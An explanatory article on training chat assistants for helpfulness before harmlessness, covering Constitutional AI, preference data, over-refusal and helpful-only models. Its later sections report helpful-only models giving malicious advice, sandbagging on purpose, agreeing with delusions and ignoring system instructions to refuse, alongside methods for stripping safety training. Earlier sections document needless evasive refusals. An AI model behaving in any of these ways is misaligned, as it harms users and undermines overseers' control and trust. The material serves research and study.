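# Training language models for helpfulness first and harmlessness second

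## Helpfulness, harmlessness and the stages of training

Training for helpfulness first and harmlessness second is a two-step way of building an AI chat assistant. Developers first train a language model to carry out every request, including harmful ones. They then use that model's answers as a starting point for training a model that refuses to help with harm but still carries out all other requests. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described the best-documented version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Helpfulness means how well a response does what the user asked. Harmlessness means avoiding responses that hurt the user or other people, or that help someone do harm.

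Anthropic began training models for helpfulness first and harmlessness second after trying, earlier in 2022, to teach both together. The resulting assistant tended to dodge awkward questions because of how developers train these models.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, developers adjust a language model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can reproduce many facts but is poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet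 gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For example, an SFT dataset might pair the question "How do I introduce my new dog to my cat?" with a good answer, and training would adjust the model to predict that answer word by word. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting abilities that the base model already has. Lambert thinks that account of post-training applies to light recipes but not to the compute-heavy ones behind the leading models.

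The next ingredient is a preference model, which reads a response and outputs a score. It learns from comparisons in which someone has marked the better of two responses. The dog-and-cat question comes from Anthropic's own instructions to its paid raters in 2022, along with several sample answers. One recommends introducing the animals slowly and in a controlled way. Another offers an invented statistic and the bad advice to feed them right next to each other. A rater picks the first, and thousands of such choices train the preference model so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

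P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point above B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 73%. At two points it is 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts those scores to use. The assistant writes a response, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model:

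reward = preference score − λ × D_KL(current model ‖ starting model)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The score is a stand-in for what people want, so the assistant learns to produce whatever the raters favoured, wisely or not.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate preference model. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents DPO and RLHF as mathematically connected, because DPO follows from a reward with a penalty of the kind described above. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and RLHF is now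 one of several components of post-training.

Harmlessness also seems to come mostly from post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found that base models have little or no preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones. The preference emerged with post-training in several families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and was stronger in larger models.

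### Two kinds of harm

In 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant clearly and concisely attempts the task and asks for details it lacks. Ideally it also redirects ill-informed requests, such as by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. A harmless assistant avoids offensive and discriminatory language, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive advice. They add that what counts as harm varies with the person, the culture and the situation. The work that followed focused less on honesty, because Anthropic's researchers expected other techniques to improve it more than human feedback would.

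Under their definition of helpfulness, the assistant should attempt the task as long as doing so isn't harmful. Without that condition, the definition would describe a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow every request and has no training to refuse or to avoid harm.

*Constitutional AI* distinguishes two kinds of harm, harming the user and helping a user who has harmful aims. The distinction affects whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Askell and colleagues argue that they need not conflict when only one person is involved. If being harmed is never in someone's interest, and withholding a benefit from them also counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same requirement. They kept two names because people find it easier in practice to tell active harm from a withheld benefit. The goals can conflict when other people are involved, because no response can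 serve everyone if, for example, one person wants help building a bomb to use against others.

### The April 2022 study

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used RLHF to train language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to be both helpful and harmless. They mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A worker chatted with a model and saw two candidate responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-team task, they wrote prompts meant to draw out bad behaviour, either toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery. They then picked the *more harmful* response, and the conversation continued from it.

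The two tasks produced separate datasets. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons. Later batches, gathered with improved models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-team comparisons. The labels were noisy, since Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. The helpfulness data may also contain a slight preference for refusal, because the detailed instructions for that task told workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests.

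Bai, Jones and colleagues first measured the conflict in the preference models. They trained these on mixtures ranging from pure helpfulness data to pure harmlessness data, in steps of 10%, and held the total at 42,000 comparisons. Preference models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50%, the accuracy of random guessing, on the other kind. A score below chance means that the model has learned a real pattern but that the pattern predicts the wrong response on the other data. The response that complies with a red-teamer's request looks more helpful, but workers marked it as more harmful.

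Mixed data largely cured this, and larger models coped better with whatever mixture they got. In another experiment the researchers kept the data fixed and changed how heavily the harmlessness errors counted in training:

total loss = helpfulness loss + w × harmlessness loss

When w was raised from 1 to 10, the 13-million-parameter preference model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons, while the 52-billion-parameter model lost 1.5%. The paper's suggested explanation is that a preference model may first separate reasonable requests from harmful ones and then score each group by its own standard, and that large models separate them better. Adding comparisons of summaries as a third kind of data did not reduce the accuracy of large preference models, so the loss came from combining helpfulness with harmlessness, not from training on several goals at once.

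The assistants also showed a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred an assistant trained purely for helpfulness to the HH model, which was trained with RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. Red-teamers also found the purely helpful assistant far easier to exploit. RLHF lowered scores on benchmarks of general ability for models below about 10 billion parameters, but mostly raised them at 13 and 52 billion. These results come from models that are now several generations old, and the trend with size will probably hold up better in newer models than any single percentage.

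The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also appeared in conversation, where many of the early HH models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Some of this behaviour remained in the final version. When asked whether one skin colour is better, it replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no opinion. This response is evasive, because it is a canned refusal that doesn't engage with the question and gives no reason, and a plain "no" would have been more helpful and more harmless.

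Bai, Jones and colleagues attributed their models' evasive replies to training too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A stock phrase such as "I can't answer that" scores very well on a red-team prompt, and the model only has to recognise that the request is harmful, which is much easier to learn than giving good help. Because workers kept choosing the more harmful response, conversations became more harmful, and after the first turn the dataset contained almost no skilful replies to harmful requests, in which the model explains its objection or even tries to talk the user out of the plan. The researchers called this skill "hostage negotiation". They partly addressed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

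Eight months later, Anthropic put more weight on the raters when explaining the evasiveness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. They also reported that after an objectionable request, the HH model could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation. They suggested that asking raters to choose the more harmful response may also have contributed. The two explanations fit together because a rater who has to choose the more harmful of two responses will hardly ever choose "I can't answer that", so it is recorded as the preferred response.

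### What the harmlessness labels measured

Anthropic released the comparisons, and other developers used them to train more than 200 models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) sampled about 4,200 conversations, a tenth of the harmlessness portion, and classified the response that the dataset marks as the harmless choice. Only 11.8% of these responses were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense, repeating the question or misunderstanding it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and counted as the better choice only because the alternative was worse.

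Some of this follows from how the data was collected. Workers picked the worse response, and the dataset recorded the other as preferred even if nobody thought it was good. Workers also had no definition of harm to follow. The red-team prompts range from violent crime to a question about what one would write with alphabet soup, and all are weighted equally.

Chehbouni and colleagues studied what a model learns from such labels by training three older models that had no extensive safety training. They trained each with SFT followed by DPO, once on only the helpfulness portion of the dataset and once on all of it. They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains both unsafe prompts and safe ones that tend to trigger needless refusals.

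| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The harmlessness data taught the models to refuse, but it also taught them to refuse safe requests (over-refusal). GPT-2 large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that used the word "older". When the researchers removed every prompt containing one of 50 identity terms, its refusal rate on safe prompts fell from 33.7% to 23.2%. OPT's rate also fell, while Pythia's rose slightly. At least part of the over-refusal therefore seems to be a reaction to particular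 words.

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken a flaw in this data for an unavoidable trade-off. Of 100 influential papers that cite the April 2022 study, half describe the trade-off as necessary for safety. The argument is persuasive for refusals of harmless questions about ethnic groups, because those refusals benefit nobody. It does not resolve the conflict over requests for help building a bomb, and Chehbouni and colleagues grant that the two principles can contradict each other in such cases. Their refusal rates should also be read with some caution. They tested small models, where the 2022 study found the conflict sharpest, and they counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so an apology for not understanding the question could be counted as a refusal. They also did the hand labelling themselves, with one reading per conversation.

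### Separating the two goals

Anthropic's December 2022 method trains for helpfulness first. Anthropic trained a helpful-only model by RLHF on helpfulness comparisons alone, then gave it red-team prompts. Its initial responses were typically harmful. The same model then criticised each response using a written principle from a short list that Anthropic calls a constitution, and rewrote the response. Anthropic then used supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten responses to produce SL-CAI, starting from a pretrained model, not the helpful-only one.

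Reinforcement learning then turns SL-CAI into RL-CAI. The preference model for this stage learns helpfulness from human comparisons, as before, but learns harmlessness from comparisons that an AI model makes by consulting the principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues therefore call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Crowdworkers don't label responses for harm in this training, so they can't reward evasive answers, and the rewritten answers give the model examples of good replies to harmful requests, which the April data lacked.

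## Why the pipeline starts from a model that does not refuse

Constitutional AI uses the helpful-only model to draft, criticise and rewrite responses to red-team prompts. *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concludes from these tasks that such a model needs general competence, a low tendency to refuse, and the ability to judge responses fairly under different safety policies.

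These jobs go to a model that doesn't refuse for four main reasons. A refusal leaves the critic little to fix, critique takes skill at following instructions, safety training may bias a model's judgement, and a first stage trained without harmlessness labels can stay the same when the safety policy changes. Some reasons have held up better than others, and they don't apply equally to all three jobs.

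### A refusal leaves little to revise

A harmful response to a red-team prompt engages with the request and contains something for the critic to point out. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" does neither, so the rewrite will probably be another refusal, and training on it would teach the evasive style that Anthropic was trying to remove.

Once a response is safe, more criticism adds little. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the draft recommends busy times and small items. The first rewrite advises against theft and mentions food banks and assistance programmes, and the next critique calls it perfect. By the fourth round, the critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned children.

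Bai and colleagues found that the rewrites were rarely evasive. This fits the idea that harmful drafts help, but the instructions to the reviser may have mattered as much. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), small models sometimes flagged and changed already harmless drafts for no reason, until the researchers listed the categories of harm and told the critic to recommend refusal only "if necessary". The revision prompt asked for a polite refusal with an explanation, which should turn a blunt rejection into something more constructive. Only R1-Llama, a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, did this consistently.

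Some training methods also need the harmful text itself. DPO and preference models need a worse response as well as a better one, unlike the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, which doesn't train on the draft. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a set of four responses to a prompt that the model should refuse: an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the disallowed content, which a model that always refuses can't write.

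### Critique and revision take skill

The helpful-only model that Bai and colleagues used sometimes wrote a critique when prompted for a revision, or the reverse. They fixed this by putting worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting).

Weaker models have more serious problems. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied the method to Llama 3-8B, and harmlessness improved by 40% while helpfulness fell by 9%. The model also showed signs of model collapse, in which training on a model's own poor output makes it worse. The paper attributes this to the quality of the revisions and suggests having a stronger model check them before fine-tuning. Larger models also judge responses more accurately. Mu and colleagues tested models of four sizes on yes-or-no questions about a response, such as whether it contains an apology. Mean accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

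This is a good reason to train for helpfulness first, but it doesn't explain why the model should have no safety training. Ko and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two versions of the same data, one with refusals and one without. Removing the refusals made the model more compliant but not more capable. The two models scored 63.6% and 63.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and neither was consistently better on the other general benchmarks.

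### Judging by an old policy

The argument about judgement is that a model trained on one safety policy will keep applying it when a developer supplies another. To illustrate this, Ko and colleagues give two models a policy that treats information about dangerous substances as harmless if it is probably available on the web, and show them an answer that lists the chemicals in bombs. The aligned model, which has ordinary safety training, calls the answer harmful despite the policy, while their helpful-only model calls it harmless.

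To measure the problem, Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called HELP (Helpfulness Evaluation without Limitations from Policies). It draws on the test set of PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of paired responses that annotators rated separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept only the 196 pairs in which the more helpful response was marked unsafe and the other was marked safe.

The researchers prompt the model to choose the more helpful response and define helpfulness as independent of harm. The prompt includes the example of detailed instructions for making methamphetamine, which would count as helpful, though extremely harmful. They randomly assigned the safer response to position A or B, so a model couldn't score well by favouring one position. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the more helpful, unsafe response.

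The table also gives each model's refusal rate across four sets of harmful or harmful-looking prompts. The first seven models all start from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Refusal rate | HELP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 71.0% | 29.6% |
| Standard SFT and DPO (the aligned model) | 53.0% | 30.1% |
| SFT without refusals | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| SFT without refusals, standard DPO | 29.7% | 50.0% |
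| SFT and DPO without preferred refusals | 17.8% | 68.9% |
| The same, with extra refusals as rejected responses (the helpful-only model) | 15.1% | 69.9% |
| Aligned model, then fine-tuned to undo its safety training | 21.6% | 52.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B (a safety classifier) | not measured | 54.1% |
| ShieldLM (a safety classifier) | not measured | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | not measured | 19.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%, give or take about 7 points on a test this small. The two safety classifiers and the model with its safety training undone are therefore no better than guessing. The aligned model and GPT-4o did far worse, so they systematically favoured the safer response even though they were prompted to ignore harm. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals from the SFT data. The extra rejected refusals changed the score by only two pairs.

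Across the seven Llama variants, models that refused less tended to judge helpfulness better, with a correlation of −0.93 between refusal rate and HELP accuracy. None of the seven had training specific to the benchmark. The correlation comes from so few, closely related models that it might be weaker across models from different developers. GPT-4o's score may not be directly comparable with the others, because Ko and colleagues forced the models they ran themselves to answer A or B, while GPT-4o could have given some other reply.

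HELP shows that concern about harm affects a judgement that is supposed to exclude it, though it doesn't directly test whether a model can apply a new safety policy. That effect is a problem for a model that compares responses on helpfulness, but less so for the critic in Constitutional AI, which is meant to find harm. The critic's old training matters most when the new policy allows something that the old one prohibited. Mu and colleagues report a related benefit from a helpful-only grader, which had higher precision in labelling disallowed content, meaning that a larger share of the responses it flagged were actually disallowed.

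Two studies from 2026 changed the policy itself. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 general-purpose and safety-specific judges. Under one altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive category was unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts, but following the new policies would have required changing more than 15%. They did about equally well on the original policy whether or not the prompt included it, which suggests that they relied mostly on what they had already learned.

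The researchers also tried a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it perfectly, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, misjudged 15 to 45% of a set of harmful texts unrelated to sport.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) got a more encouraging result. They gave four small aligned models records of what AI agents had done, along with a strict or a lenient policy. Switching from strict to lenient changed 32 to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. But merely rewording a policy changed up to 9% of verdicts beyond the usual variation between identical runs, so a changed verdict doesn't prove the judge understood the change in policy.

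The two results are compatible. Weng and colleagues kept the categories of harm the same and changed how serious a violation had to be to count, while Alloula and colleagues changed which subjects counted as harmful. Aligned judges may apply a new threshold more easily than a rule that reclassifies a whole category as safe or unsafe.

Neither study shows that a helpful-only judge would do better, and rewording the task may be an easier remedy. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. The wording was clearly part of the problem, although the judges still did not fully comply with the altered policies.

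### Changing the policy without new labels

Human labels reflect the policy in force when people wrote them, along with the labellers' own assumptions. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators comparing responses to messages about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. Mu and colleagues note that fixing such problems often means relabelling old data or collecting more.

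If the first stage has no harmlessness labels, developers can keep it and redo only the second stage when the policy changes. Bai and colleagues gave this as one of their motives for Constitutional AI. A developer edits the principles, and models produce new rewrites and comparisons. People still have to write the policy and check that the AI applies it properly. Mu and colleagues, for example, labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the prompts for their grader.

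But developers can also add a policy to a model that already has safety training. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts with ordinary aligned models. A strong language model is given the new policy and writes requests that would violate it. One copy of the model being trained, the teacher, receives each request together with the policy. Another copy, the student, receives only the request and writes a response. Training then moves the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. This method is called self-distillation because the model learns from a copy of itself. It needs no harmful drafts or human labels.

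On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method reduced the average success rate of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) from 31.5% to 7.0%. The model complied with 88.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, down from 94.4%, and its average score on general benchmarks rose slightly. The method also reduced harmful responses under separate policies for medicine, law and finance.

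PolicyAlign weakens the case for returning to a helpful-only model whenever the rules become stricter. But Wu and colleagues only tested policies that restrict what a model may do. If a new policy permits something the model has learned to refuse, the old refusals could still interfere, because the teacher may refuse even with the new policy in its prompt.

### Pretrained and aligned substitutes

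A pretrained model with examples in its prompt might replace the helpful-only model. It has not been trained to refuse, and Nguyen found that base models have little or no preference for harmless tasks. However, it is weak at following instructions. Bai and colleagues expected that extensive prompting could make a pretrained model helpful and able to follow instructions without human feedback, but they left this for future work.

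The researchers' pipeline already used pretrained models for some steps. A pretrained model wrote about three-quarters of the red-team prompts from examples, and one usually compared responses for harmlessness during reinforcement learning. When the researchers wanted written reasoning before each verdict, they switched to the helpful-only model because it typically wrote better reasoning. So a pretrained model can choose between two responses but has more difficulty writing a long critique.

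An aligned model could take over the revision. Rewriting a harmful answer to make it safe doesn't conflict with safety training, and the model can revise text that another model wrote. The main risk is that it will replace the answer with a curt refusal. An aligned model can often be the critic too, as long as the new policy matches its training or is stricter in familiar ways.

The case for using a helpful-only model is therefore strongest when writing the harmful draft. Aligned models produce harmful answers only when their safety training fails, so a collection of their drafts would contain few of the requests they handle well.

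### Safety data from the model being trained

Some recent methods avoid harmful drafts altogether. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Training for reasoning can weaken earlier safety training, but Lee and colleagues suspected that the models could still recognise harm.

The pipeline puts an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." A frozen copy of the model then writes its reasoning and a refusal. It answers benign prompts without the instruction. A safety classifier removes unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest. The instruction doesn't appear in the training data, so the model learns to refuse without it.

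ThinkSafe reduced Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.2% to 9.6%. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 74.5% to 77.2%, and refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 0.8% to 2.8%. ThinkSafe had the best average safety score on six of the seven models tested. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which a method using a larger teacher made safer but at a greater loss of reasoning ability.

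Lee and colleagues explain the advantage of a model's own responses with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that the classifier accepts a share α of the model's normal responses to a prompt. For any set of accepted responses that developers might use as a training target,

D_KL(target ‖ model) = −log α + D_KL(target ‖ model's own accepted responses)

The first term is the minimum change needed to exclude unsafe responses. If the classifier accepts a quarter of the model's responses, this term is log 4, or about 1.39. The second term is zero only when the target matches the model's own accepted responses, so another model's style adds to the change training has to make. The refusal instruction also alters the responses somewhat, so ThinkSafe doesn't reach the minimum on harmful prompts.

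In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safety data from a DeepSeek model of similar size. Pipelines that use a different model for the revision could cause a similar loss, although it may depend on the pair of models.

Without the refusal instruction, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average rate of safety failures, counting both harmful answers and needless refusals, from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas with the instruction the rate fell to 4.5%. In the version without it, Lee and colleagues sampled five normal responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answered safely half the time had only about a 3% chance of being kept, so the data mostly contained prompts that the model already handled well.

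The wording of the instruction also matters. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also use a copy of the model as a teacher in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, but they keep it frozen, while PolicyAlign updates its teacher during training. They compare instructions by how often each one turns the teacher's unsafe response into a safe one. Among the instructions they trained with, this rate ranged from 9% to 78%. In all three models they tested, a higher rate led to fewer harmful responses after training.

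*EOPSA* (2026) gives its teacher even more explicit directions in the prompt. The teacher must refuse harmful requests with no partial compliance, and it must answer benign ones without safety disclaimers. Because the developer has already sorted the requests, the teacher doesn't have to decide which are harmful, a judgment that makes up much of the critic's job.

These results show that developers can produce useful safety data without a helpful-only model. But ThinkSafe relies on safety knowledge from earlier training, and Lee and colleagues warn that it may not work on base models without it. ThinkSafe's benchmarks measure how often a model gives harmful answers or refuses needlessly, but not whether it engages with the question and explains its reasons when it refuses. Getting models to do this was one of the main aims of rewriting harmful drafts.

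## How a helpful-only model is made, and its side effects

Developers make a helpful-only model by leaving harmlessness out of the training data, by filtering out refusals, or by rewarding answers to harmful requests. Some combine these methods. The resulting model refuses less, but training it to comply with harmful requests can also change its behaviour when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found helpful-only models that gave malicious advice, agreed with delusions or ignored instructions to refuse. Most of these faults seem to come from how developers trained the models, and more careful training reduces several of them.

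### Leaving out the harmlessness data

In 2022, Bai and colleagues used the simplest method, which is RLHF on the helpfulness comparisons alone. It needs no examples of harmful answers, because complying with a harmful request already looks more helpful than refusing. The workers' instructions about highly inappropriate requests probably left some pressure to refuse.

Anthropic could train this way because it had collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. Many developers instead fine-tune on answers from existing chatbots, and some of those answers are refusals.

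### Filtering out refusals

Ko and colleagues built their helpful-only model from public data of this kind, using a method they call Refusal-Avoidant Instruction Learning (RAIL). They started from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, so they had no earlier safety training to undo.

For supervised fine-tuning, Ko and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They ran a classifier over every answer and cut each conversation at its first refusal. The classifier flagged about 833,000 of 1.96 million answers, or 42%. ChatGPT is very unlikely to have refused that many requests on safety grounds, especially since the researchers used a version of the dataset without toxic conversations, so the filter probably removed many other answers too. They acknowledge that it doesn't separate safety refusals from cases where the model doesn't know the answer.

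For DPO they used UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They removed the 42% of pairs in which the classifier marked the preferred response as a refusal. They kept the pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal, because those pairs discourage refusing. They then took the 10% of the remaining pairs whose rejected response complied most clearly and had GPT-4o mini write a refusal to each prompt. For each one, they added a new pair with that refusal as the rejected response. Adding harmful answers as preferred responses would also have worked in principle, but few capable models will write them.

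The DPO loss for a single pair shows what the extra refusals do:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))])

P is the probability the model in training gives a response, and P₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began. The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, as in the preference model's formula, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. When the rejected response is a refusal, reducing the loss makes refusing less likely relative to answering, without anyone having to write a harmful answer.

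The refusal rate fell from 53.0% for the aligned model to 15.1% for the RAIL model, mostly because of the filter. Even unfiltered DPO discourages refusals somewhat, because UltraFeedback pairs where only the rejected response refuses are more than twice as common as pairs where only the preferred response refuses.

The next table compares general ability. The last column shows the aligned model after a published attack that fine-tunes away its safety training.

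| Benchmark | Aligned model | RAIL model | Aligned model after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.70 | 7.29 | 6.33 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user questions) | 21.6% | 24.6% | 4.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.2% | 66.3% | 23.4% |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 27.7% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 49.4% | 47.7% | 34.0% |

As on MMLU, leaving out refusals did little harm to general ability. The GPQA scores are all close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they are little evidence either way. The attack did far more damage. This favours building a helpful-only model from pretrained weights over removing the safety training from an aligned one, although other removal methods may do less damage.

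RAIL also made the model attempt more questions it can't answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the aligned model left 20.0% unanswered and the helpful-only model only 2.4%. Ko and colleagues conclude that factual reliability held up, because accuracy on attempted questions went from 4.6% to 4.8%. But with accuracy that low, almost every extra attempt is an error, so the share of all questions answered wrongly rose from about 76% to 93%.

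### Rewarding an answer to every query

Ko and colleagues tested their model's ability, refusals and judgement, but not whether it had become malicious in ordinary conversation. OpenAI tested for this in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI filtered safety-relevant queries and refusals out of the post-training data, then used a reward model to train GPT-4o to answer every query, including requests for cruel insults and for instructions for self-harm and other dangerous or illegal activities.

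Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They gave models 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They used a GPT-4o grader to count the responses that showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

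The helpful-only model scored 7% before any further training, and its failures fell in a few narrow areas. In about half of them, it suggested suicide to users who had asked how to handle an ordinary problem. Most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. Wang and colleagues attribute these responses to the helpful-only training, which included harmful requests in the same areas. The model seems to have started volunteering content that it was trained to supply on request.

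Later training could make this worse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only model on some harmless human-written datasets, or on examples of cheating in coding tests, its score rose to as much as three times the original, still mostly in the same areas. Other harmless datasets lowered the score or left it about the same. The researchers don't know whether this would happen with other helpful-only models.

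The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one, but supervised fine-tuning on bad answers affected helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o about equally. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own responses. If so, continuing reinforcement learning directly from a helpful-only model is risky. Constitutional AI avoids this risk because SL-CAI starts from a pretrained model.

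### Faults in existing helpful-only models

In June 2026, researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two AI safety research programmes, published a broader study of helpful-only models. They tested versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested Jinx, which was made from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and an "abliterated" version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, meaning one whose parameters had been edited to suppress refusals.

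| Fault | Models that showed it |
|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Jinx (often), abliterated Qwen, Sonnet 4 (rarely) |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5 (often), Opus 4.5 (sometimes) |
| Regret after complying | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agreement with users' delusions | Jinx, abliterated Qwen, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 |
| Harmful help despite an instruction to refuse | Most of the five |
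| Deliberate underperformance, more than in the ordinary version | Opus 4.5 |
| Answers slanted towards the Chinese Communist Party | Jinx, abliterated Qwen |

The severity of the misalignment varied widely. Jinx's responses recommended crimes, expressed a wish for world domination and sometimes cited an invented system instruction to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4's responses mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. This preference is an unsurprising result of training a model not to refuse, but the researchers warn that it could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

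To test for regret, the researchers let a model answer a harmful request and then asked it about its answer. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often called their own answers inappropriate. Their training had changed whether they complied much more than it had changed how they judged the request when asked about it.

Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when they were instructed to refuse in a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. They followed other system prompts, so the training had apparently taught them to override safety instructions in particular.

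The test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, used simple arithmetic. The models received a goal and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with it. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it. The helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy and gave wrong answers much more often.

The political results show that a model can stop refusing and still give slanted answers. On questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the ordinary Qwen3.5 model refused about 21% of the time and gave a pro-party answer 72.5% of the time. Its abliterated version no longer refused, but 96.5% of its answers were pro-party. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 gave no pro-party answers, so the slant came from Qwen's earlier training.

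### Anti-refusal training and a written character

The makers of these models had not published their training methods, so the researchers trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In their simple version, anti-refusal training, they used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the models to comply with harmful requests, and included mathematics problems to preserve ability.

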